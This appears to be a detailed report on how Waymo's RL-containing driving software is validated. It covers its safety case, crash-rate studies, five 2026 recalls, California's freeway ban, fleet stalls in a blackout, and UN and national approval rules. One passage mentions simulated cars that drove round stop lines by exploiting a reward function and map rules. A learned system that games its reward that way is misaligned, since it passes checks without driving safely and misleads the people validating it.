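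No recall notice attributes a fault to RL. The notices describe what the software did wrong, such as giving one hazard priority over another, but not how Waymo trained the part responsible. The failures below are evidence about how a large driving system that contains RL is validated, but nobody outside the company can tell whether a different training method would have avoided them.

### How Waymo approves a release

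Waymo's safety case aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's safety standards. Favarò and colleagues set out the approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), which sorts hazards by whether they come from the hardware and architecture, the driving behaviour or daily operations. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), gives criteria for reviewing the remaining risk in each new software release. After a release, according to the recall notices, a Field Safety Committee can restrict the cars or order an urgent update, and a Safety Board decides whether to recall.

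One test compares Waymo's software with a model of a human driver that the company calls NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Engineers simulate emergencies in which another road user makes the mistake, such as running a red light. They run each emergency once with the software and once with NIEON, then compare collisions and likely injuries. In reconstructions of a small set of fatal crashes in an Arizona suburb, the software prevented 75% of the collisions and NIEON prevented 62.5%.

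NIEON is a demanding benchmark because it models a driver who is always attentive, while real drivers look at their phones. But it only compares the car with such a driver in the same situation, as a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 showed. A child ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo's car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo claims that an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child considerably harder. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reports minor injuries.

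Waymo's comparison assumes a starting speed of 17 mph. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 11.7 metres to stop from 17 mph and 5.9 metres from 10 mph. A cautious parent driving past a line of double-parked cars at school drop-off time might already have slowed to 10 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car was careful enough for the place and time, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo's comparison cannot settle that question because it starts when the child appears.

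The last part of the method is to expand in stages. California's utilities commission allowed Waymo's robotaxis onto highways in March 2024, and turned down a request from Los Angeles's transport department for hearings on disputed facts (The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*). Waymo said then that it had no immediate plans to use the permission. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

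Software releases also go out in stages, but a small first stage is likely to miss rare faults. If 100 cars run a new release for 25 days at 150 miles a day, they cover 375,000 miles, and a fault that occurs on average once in a million miles has a 31% chance of appearing. A fleet of 3,000 cars with the same daily mileage would meet that fault about every two days.

### Crash rates against human drivers

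Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025. It covers driving without a human at the wheel through January 2025. The team took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and matched the human benchmark to the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same cities.

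Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag and crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

Waymo's claimed safety gains have since grown. In November 2025, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* gave the company's figure as 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. A year later Potter gives 95% fewer, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, without a mileage or a margin of error. The margin matters because serious crashes are few. If the benchmark predicts 20 and the fleet has 3, the reduction is 85%. But a count of 3 is consistent with a true average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the real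 reduction could be anywhere from 56% to 97%.

Critics have several objections to the benchmark:

- Police records miss many minor human crashes, so analysts scale the human figure up. If the records hold 100 injury crashes and a third of all such crashes go unrecorded, the true number is 150. A Waymo count of 30 is then a reduction of 80% instead of 70%, and part of the result rests on an estimate.
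- Average drivers include drunk ones and people in old cars without automatic braking. A newer car with a sober driver would be harder to beat.
- Most of the study's authors work for Waymo, which also supplies the mileage.
- The miles come mostly from surface streets, and from many software versions.

An insurance-claims study by Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo's advantage was only slightly smaller against human drivers in recent car models. Insurance claims also depend less on police records. Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but the exact percentage reduction is much less certain.

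The objection about software versions is harder to answer. At five miles a trip, half a million trips a week come to 2.5 million miles. At that pace, showing that a single release has a death rate no higher than the American average would take about two years, and Waymo replaces its software many times in that period. Showing the same for injuries would take less than two weeks.

Fleet growth also confuses the public debate because it can raise the number of accidents, but only the crash rate reflects how well the software drives. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

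The benchmark also leaves out dangerous acts that do not end in a crash, which make up nearly all the events in Waymo's recalls.

### Five recalls in a year

The table lists the five notices. The first three rows come from the notices themselves, and the November rows come from press accounts, mainly Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Notice | Fault | Vehicles | What Waymo linked to it | Remedy |
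|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Moves off while a school bus still has its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Slows for a flooded lane on a faster road but may not stop | 3,791 | 1 event | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones and drives on at speed | 3,871 | 13 entries | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
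| 26E086, November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | No freeway driving for now |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Moves off when it loses sight of an officer who has stopped it | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

Press reports give different vehicle counts. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, cites a report that gives 3,871 for the November recalls, but that is the June figure. The correct counts mainly reflect the size of the driverless fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covered 672 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212. A fault that would occur once in ten years in one car would occur more than once a day in a fleet of 4,488.

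### The update that broke the school-bus rule

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had approached a stopped bus from a side street and driven past the front of it.

Waymo traced a related fault to an interaction between two parts of its software, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

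The feature had been harmless before the change, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. Either part would probably have passed a test on its own. The fault is also unusual in connecting the two kinds of failure, because a rule meant to prevent congestion created the risk of a collision with a child.

Waymo identified the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, about a week after it had rolled the release out broadly. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed buses. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo writes that it installed the fix in stages "following successful validation". The last car was updated eight weeks after the first case, which is quick for a car recall, but schools were in session during that time.

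The remedy did not end the violations. Austin's school district documented 19, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. At least five in Austin came after Waymo told the district it had issued a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy worked, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour and has had no citation since March 2026.

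Some of the later violations had a different cause. In January 2026, a car that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a Waymo remote worker wrongly confirmed that it could, according to HeadTopics, a news aggregator and not a strong source. If that account is right, the software fix could not have prevented the violation. Waymo's notice deals with one mechanism, but the regulator and the schools care about every bus that a car passes, so validation should have counted them all, whatever the cause.

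### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross but continued at a lower speed. The sensors had worked, and the fault was in the decision to continue. Stopping in a 40 mph lane risks a collision from behind, so software that weighs that risk against the risk of driving through the water could choose to slow down, which is the wrong choice if the water is deep.

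The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. It did not change the driving software at first. Narrowing the domain is a sound emergency measure because it needs no new software and takes effect at once. But it depends on the forecast and the map, so it would not protect cars from flooding caused by a burst water main on a dry day. NHTSA accepted the interim measure but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

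### Was the June remedy validated before the cars returned?

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after making operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company took its cars off freeways again on 19 May.

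All 13 entries happened on three days. Every car runs the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Statistically, the entries are therefore closer to three failures than to 13. Waymo could also have protected the other six cars if it had passed the location of the day's first entry to the fleet in time.

The remedy made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more once a car had entered a zone. According to Waymo's amended notice of 2 July, installation began on 16 June, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and the last car had the update by 29 June. Some press reports put the return in July, and Freedom Bunker says it started in Phoenix on 29 July. This may be because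 cars went back to freeways a month before paying passengers did.

Neither version of the notice mentions validation, although Waymo did claim it in the school-bus notice. Waymo almost certainly ran simulations of closed lanes before 25 June, because its release process calls for them, but it has published no results. The nine days between the first installation and the first freeway trips would have left little time to learn from the updated cars on real roads.

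Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the November notices, describes lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked with cones.

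That makes 11 entries in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The fleet grew by about 16% in between, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures the cars met in either period. The remedy may have lowered the rate per closure, but it clearly did not solve the problem. By the autumn, Waymo had tried two sets of operational limits and one software update.

If the cars pass 1,000 closures a week, one wrong entry per 500 closures would produce two a week, about what happened in October and November. To support the claim by showing at 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 500, Waymo would have needed about 1,500 closures in a row without a wrong entry. The closures would have to differ, because 1,500 copies of the same cone layout count as one test. A simulator can generate that many, but only in layouts the engineers thought of. Driving past real closures with a trained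 specialist at the wheel, at perhaps a few dozen a night, would take weeks. Waymo still tests this way on freeways, according to Potter.

### The police officer behind the traffic

The other November recall concerns an officer directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction on 8 May 2026, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

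The software recognised the officer's hand signal correctly, but Waymo found that it stopped applying the instruction when the officer was out of sight. In Markov decision process terms, the state was incomplete. It has to include the officer's instruction to wait even after the sensors lose sight of the officer, since nothing else in the scene contains that information. The software would have passed a test that only checked whether cars obey visible hand signals.

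Waymo installed its update between mid-September and 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. The crash happened more than four months before the first update. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle such junctions.

### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The order covers both the commercial service and driverless testing, and has no end date. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety".

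The order is based on two events as well as the pattern since May. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The car drove on to the shoulder, and officers used their vehicles to block it. Any crew clearing debris ahead would have assumed that no traffic could reach them.

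Before it lets Waymo back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not published a passing threshold. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, so in practice the order has applied well beyond the state. Rules the DMV adopted on 28 April allow it to impose targeted limits like this one. Unlike suspending a permit, such a limit lets service continue on surface streets, where the crash record is good.

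Waymo points out that the Route 101 events caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV's argument, which does not depend on crashes, is stronger here. The people at risk in a closed lane are workers on foot who reasonably expect it to be empty. With no collision reported in 24 recorded entries, the formula for failure-free trials supports only the claim that fewer than one entry in eight ends in a collision.

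### Why one outage stops many cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars stalled at the unlit signals and blocked streets until the company suspended service. HeadTopics reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo explained what had happened in a post a few days later. Its software correctly treats a dark signal as an all-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the blackout, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

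Requests can back up quickly. Suppose 20 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so the team handles 40 a minute. On a normal day it gets 10 a minute, and no car waits. In a blackout it gets 60 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes it reaches 300 requests, and a car that sends a new one waits seven and a half minutes. The car waits in a traffic lane and holds up the traffic behind it, including human drivers, other robotaxis and the vans sent to tow stalled ones.

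Fleet statistics gathered on normal days don't reveal the risk of many cars stalling at once. If 1,000 cars each spent one hour in 1,000 stalled, independently of one another, one car would be stalled at any given time on average, and 20 at once would practically never happen. A blackout that stalled all 1,000 cars for one hour in every 1,000 would give the same average. The formula for failure-free trials assumes that failures are independent, but identical cars that send the same request to the same team do not fail independently.

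Baidu's driverless taxis have also stopped in large numbers, in Wuhan. In August 2023 about ten cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach during a music festival. Cruise blamed crowded mobile networks, which had slowed its connection to the cars. The shared resource was the radio link, rather than the staff as in the blackout.

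Letting cars cross dark signals without asking would reduce congestion but add some risk of collision. Waymo said it was adapting its confirmations to the size of its fleet. If none of the 7,000 crossings ended in a crash, they support a crash rate below about one in 2,300, which is weak evidence for a manoeuvre that a whole fleet might make many thousands of times in one evening. It would be less risky for cars to pull over to the kerb before they send a request, or for the dispatch system to stop sending cars into a district as soon as several there need help. A test of either measure has to simulate the whole fleet with all the signals switched off together, because the problem would not have appeared in a simulation of one car at one dark junction.

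These stoppages don't count as crashes, so they don't appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. A regulator could ask for a separate figure, such as how many minutes stalled cars block traffic lanes per 100,000 trips, reported as an average and for the worst single day.

### An investigation on the second day

Investigators had little road evidence to examine in Tesla's case, unlike in Waymo's. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. An earlier NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology was based on 58 incident reports, according to BGR. Those investigating Waymo could use evidence from millions of miles of driving and notices that identify the faulty release by date.

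After one day, even 100 cars driving 200 miles each would have covered only 20,000 miles, fewer than the CIRCLES cars drove in their test week. NHTSA could not yet judge from road results whether the Cybercab is safer than a human driver, as Tesla claims for its technology. At that stage the evidence has to come from the developer's tests and safety case. Waymo has published its methods but few of the results for any one release, and Tesla does not appear to have published a comparable safety case.

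## The UN regulation on automated driving systems and its national counterparts

In most large car markets outside North America, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two instruments with largely the same content, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

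### Two instruments for two kinds of market

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a design to a national authority, which checks documents, watches tests and issues a certificate before the first sale. R185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's certificates, but the United States, Canada and China are not members. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA tests some of these vehicles after sale and can order a recall.

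At an earlier meeting, the American delegation urged the UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, not to start a process that would exclude these three countries, and offered to sponsor a parallel text, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the negotiations. That text, GTR 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the three countries and leaves enforcement to each member, so it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members start their own procedures to write all or part of a GTR into national law, and notify WP.29 if they cannot.

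R185 is not in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect on 30 January 2027, except in countries that objected or gave notice that they would not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about one month, which contradicts the notice. R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Yard trucks that never use public roads remain under machinery law.

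### What a manufacturer has to show

An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard has no required crash rate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

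The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, the set of processes and responsibilities for keeping the product safe from design to retirement. Auditors check it, and at a company like Waymo they would want to know who can stop a software release and how quickly a report from the road reaches that person.

The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". Evidence for the safety case must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. For a claim that a car stays out of closed lanes, for example, the track tests would check that the sensors and brakes behave as they do in the simulator.

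WP.29's members have also been writing a guidance document. GRVA submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the WP.29 session of 16–20 November. GlobalAutoRegs lists its subjects, which range from test environments and the structure of a safety case to monitoring after sale, and reports that the May draft introduced no new obligations. In April the European Commission had proposed that manufacturers judge test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, type of scenario and compliance with road rules, and by combinations of these. Combinations matter because a car tested on every type of road and in every kind of weather may still not have been tested at a roundabout in snow.

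The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible. For braking, it can compare simulated stops with measured ones, but the behavior of simulated road users is much harder to check, as GIGAFLOW's results in other simulators showed.

An assessor reviews all this and, according to Sidley, may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. Under the Commission's April proposal for the guidance, these confirmatory tests may be virtual and may cover conditions inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 simulated results and 20 of them are wrong. An assessor who reruns 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and rerunning 150 raises the chance to 96%. Random reruns cannot reveal a scenario that the manufacturer left out, so the assessor also needs its own scenarios, such as the starts beside the obstacle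 that exposed the simulated delivery vehicle's weakness.

In the same round of proposals, the Commission revised the guidance on systems that hand control back to a person. An earlier draft referred to numbers of test users and methods for choosing the sample size. The revision dropped both and encouraged manufacturers to explain the scenarios they chose. Sample size matters because even if 20 volunteers all take over in time, the result only supports a failure rate below about one in seven.

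After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety events, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for automated driving. The Commission has studied measures that might give early warning of crashes, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 1 means the measure always ranks a crash as riskier than normal driving and 0.5 is no better than chance. A measure with that score might flag 80% of dangerous moments and 20% of normal ones. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, there would be about 2,500 false alarms for each correct one. Such measures could show that a new release drives closer to other cars on average, but they could not identify which individual events to report.

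### Training data, rewards and retraining

Driving systems trained with RL fall under the same requirements as any other automated driving system. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of R185, GTR 26 and the guidance list no requirement on training data or reward functions. The draft GTR did contain a statement on the use of AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) shows that the international associations of carmakers (OICA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA) submitted a paper in December 2025 to clarify that statement.

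A manufacturer may still include the reward function in its safety case, and an assessor would have good reason to request it. Someone who had read the Tartu simulator's reward function and map rules could have predicted that cars would drive round its stop lines and tested for it, which would not have been possible with only a list of passed scenarios.

The rules on learning after approval are clearer. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, software in regulated safety systems does not train itself on the road, and retraining produces a new version. The manufacturer must validate and verify that version again, have it reassessed, and install it under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates. OICA had accepted in 2022 that a new AI version of software relevant to approval needs approval. These rules are stricter than those for retrained planners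 under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, a set of audited company processes for data, model development, validation and changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would fill part of the gap on training data. It is also meant to avoid new approvals for model updates, but Waymo's record is a reason for caution about this, because an audit could have found the company's release process satisfactory even though its August 2025 release had the school-bus fault.

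Japan raised a different problem the same month. Some developers now use end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. Japan's paper lists concerns about how such models reach decisions, whether engineers can reproduce a failure, and how investigators would find the cause of a crash. Difficulty in finding the cause could conflict with the guidance. Under a proposal from SAE, the engineering society, a manufacturer whose system collides during approval testing must analyse the root cause and show that it has dealt with any part the system played. With an end-to-end system, the manufacturer might be able to show only that the retrained version no longer crashes in that scenario. Japan proposes to identify the issues before considering any amendments, and the working group's plan for the second phase runs to 2028.

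### Whether a blocked road has to be reported

R185 covers congestion as a matter of driving behaviour. An automated car must not unreasonably disrupt traffic, but the UK has proposed guidance that would let it join from an on-ramp or wait to turn across oncoming traffic even though others have to adjust their speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The simulated car that stopped on the ramp would presumably break the rule.

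Reporting is a separate duty, and the published summaries do not list a blocked road as a reportable occurrence. Some of the reporting thresholds depend on the event data recorder, which stores the moments around a crash. A car that stops gently in a lane would not trigger the recorder. Manufacturers must also report performance issues that present an unreasonable risk to safety. SAE proposed that the guidance base this judgement on an issue's frequency and severity. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would delete a reference to reduced safety margins.

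A mass stoppage could look minor by that measure. If 1,000 cars stalled on one evening in a year of 26 million trips, the rate would be one stall in 26,000 trips, and most of the stalls would hurt nobody. An ambulance blocked by the stalled cars would be a stronger reason to report, but the manufacturer might not hear about it.

Delegates have recognised parts of this gap in proposals for amendments. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK suggested possible requirements for how a car should behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. A second British paper leaves open the question of reporting after a car has stopped itself to reduce risk.

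### China, the European Union, Britain and the United States

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. A Level 3 system drives the vehicle but may require a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must drive without needing anyone to take over. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

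If nobody takes over from a Level 3 car, it must be able to change lanes and try to reach the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the system until the vehicle has been restarted. An inspector can check each of these requirements on a track. A car that stopped in a live lane to wait for remote staff would be hard to defend under these rules, but they do not address a whole fleet stopping at once.

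The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's own approval rules. It contains performance requirements, tests and parameters for the traffic scenarios. Its preamble explains that automated driving is so complex that manufacturers must also submit a documented argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. EU law can adopt UN regulations as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, so R185 could eventually offer manufacturers a second route to approval. The EU AI Act's road-traffic category, which could cover learned traffic signals, is separate from these approval rules.

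Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves most of the detail to later rules. The Act followed a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommended that a vehicle first get technical approval and that an authority then decide whether to authorise it as self-driving, with a safety case as part of the assessment. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

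The United States helped to write GTR 26 but has no federal approval step and requires no safety case. Its safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA has been adapting them to driverless vehicles. In March 2026, for example, NHTSA (2026) proposed dropping the requirement for a gear-position display in vehicles without manual controls. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and encounters with emergency responders. Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned the last two. Manufacturers must report crashes, but a car that stalls without hitting anything does not count as a crash. States regulate some of what the federal rules leave out, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

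| Rules | Who decides before public use | Fixed requirements for driving | Place of the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| R185 | National approval authority | Few pass marks; the assessor can run confirmatory tests | Central |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Government | Detailed, for example on how and where to stop | Builds on the draft GTR |
| EU, 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Performance requirements, tests and scenario parameters | Supplements the tests |
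| Britain, 2024 Act | Government, in two stages | Mostly left to later rules | Part of the second stage |
| United States, federal | Manufacturer | None | Voluntary |

### Fixed tests against safety cases

A fixed test can be very precise. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping, specifies which cut-ins a car has to survive. When a slower vehicle moves into the lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision at that moment is more than

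v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that starts to brake after 0.35 seconds and slows at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Two inspectors with the same measurements will reach the same verdict.

The test's precision also limits what a pass shows. Developers could train a policy on this exact manoeuvre, as with the delivery vehicle's starts near the obstacle. A pass would then be evidence only about cut-ins at that deceleration, not about cones or flooded roads. Rules also go out of date. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US Department of Transportation points out that many American standards specify test inputs and hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s.

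The main argument for safety cases is that they let each developer use the evidence that suits its design. A company with an RL planner could submit a proof about a small network, or the record of an independent brake. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company that worked with the University of York and others, advised the British government against prescriptive rules for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. The AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators in North America, backed the draft GTR's preference for performance-based requirements.

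Safety cases have a poor record when nobody challenges them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The manufacturer of an automated driving system also writes the safety argument, chooses the scenarios and owns the simulator.

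An authority needs people who can read a learned driving system's safety case critically, and the materials to work from. A UK paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in R185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Published safety cases can also contain serious errors, such as the swapped codes for "crashed" and "reached the goal" in the delivery vehicle's case. Smaller authorities may not have anyone who would notice such errors, yet other members of the 1958 agreement would generally have to recognise their approvals.

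Another response is to restrict the technology itself. In 2022 the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, told GRVA that it preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, and called this a conservative position, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Such a restriction would rule out drivers trained by RL. Supervised learning makes training easier to audit because an assessor can inspect a fixed dataset, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is safe. The ACAS Xu networks were trained that way and still steered a simulated drone into a collision.

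Regulators have kept fixed tests where they already have good ones. In January 2026 GRVA approved a proposal to remove draft provisions that would have let manufacturers use the safety case to show stability performance under the braking rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could add similar minimum tests for known hazards, for example by testing cars on 30 secret cone layouts that it changes every year. A car that misread one layout in 500 would still pass all 30 about 94% of the time, so the authority would also need reports from cars on the road.
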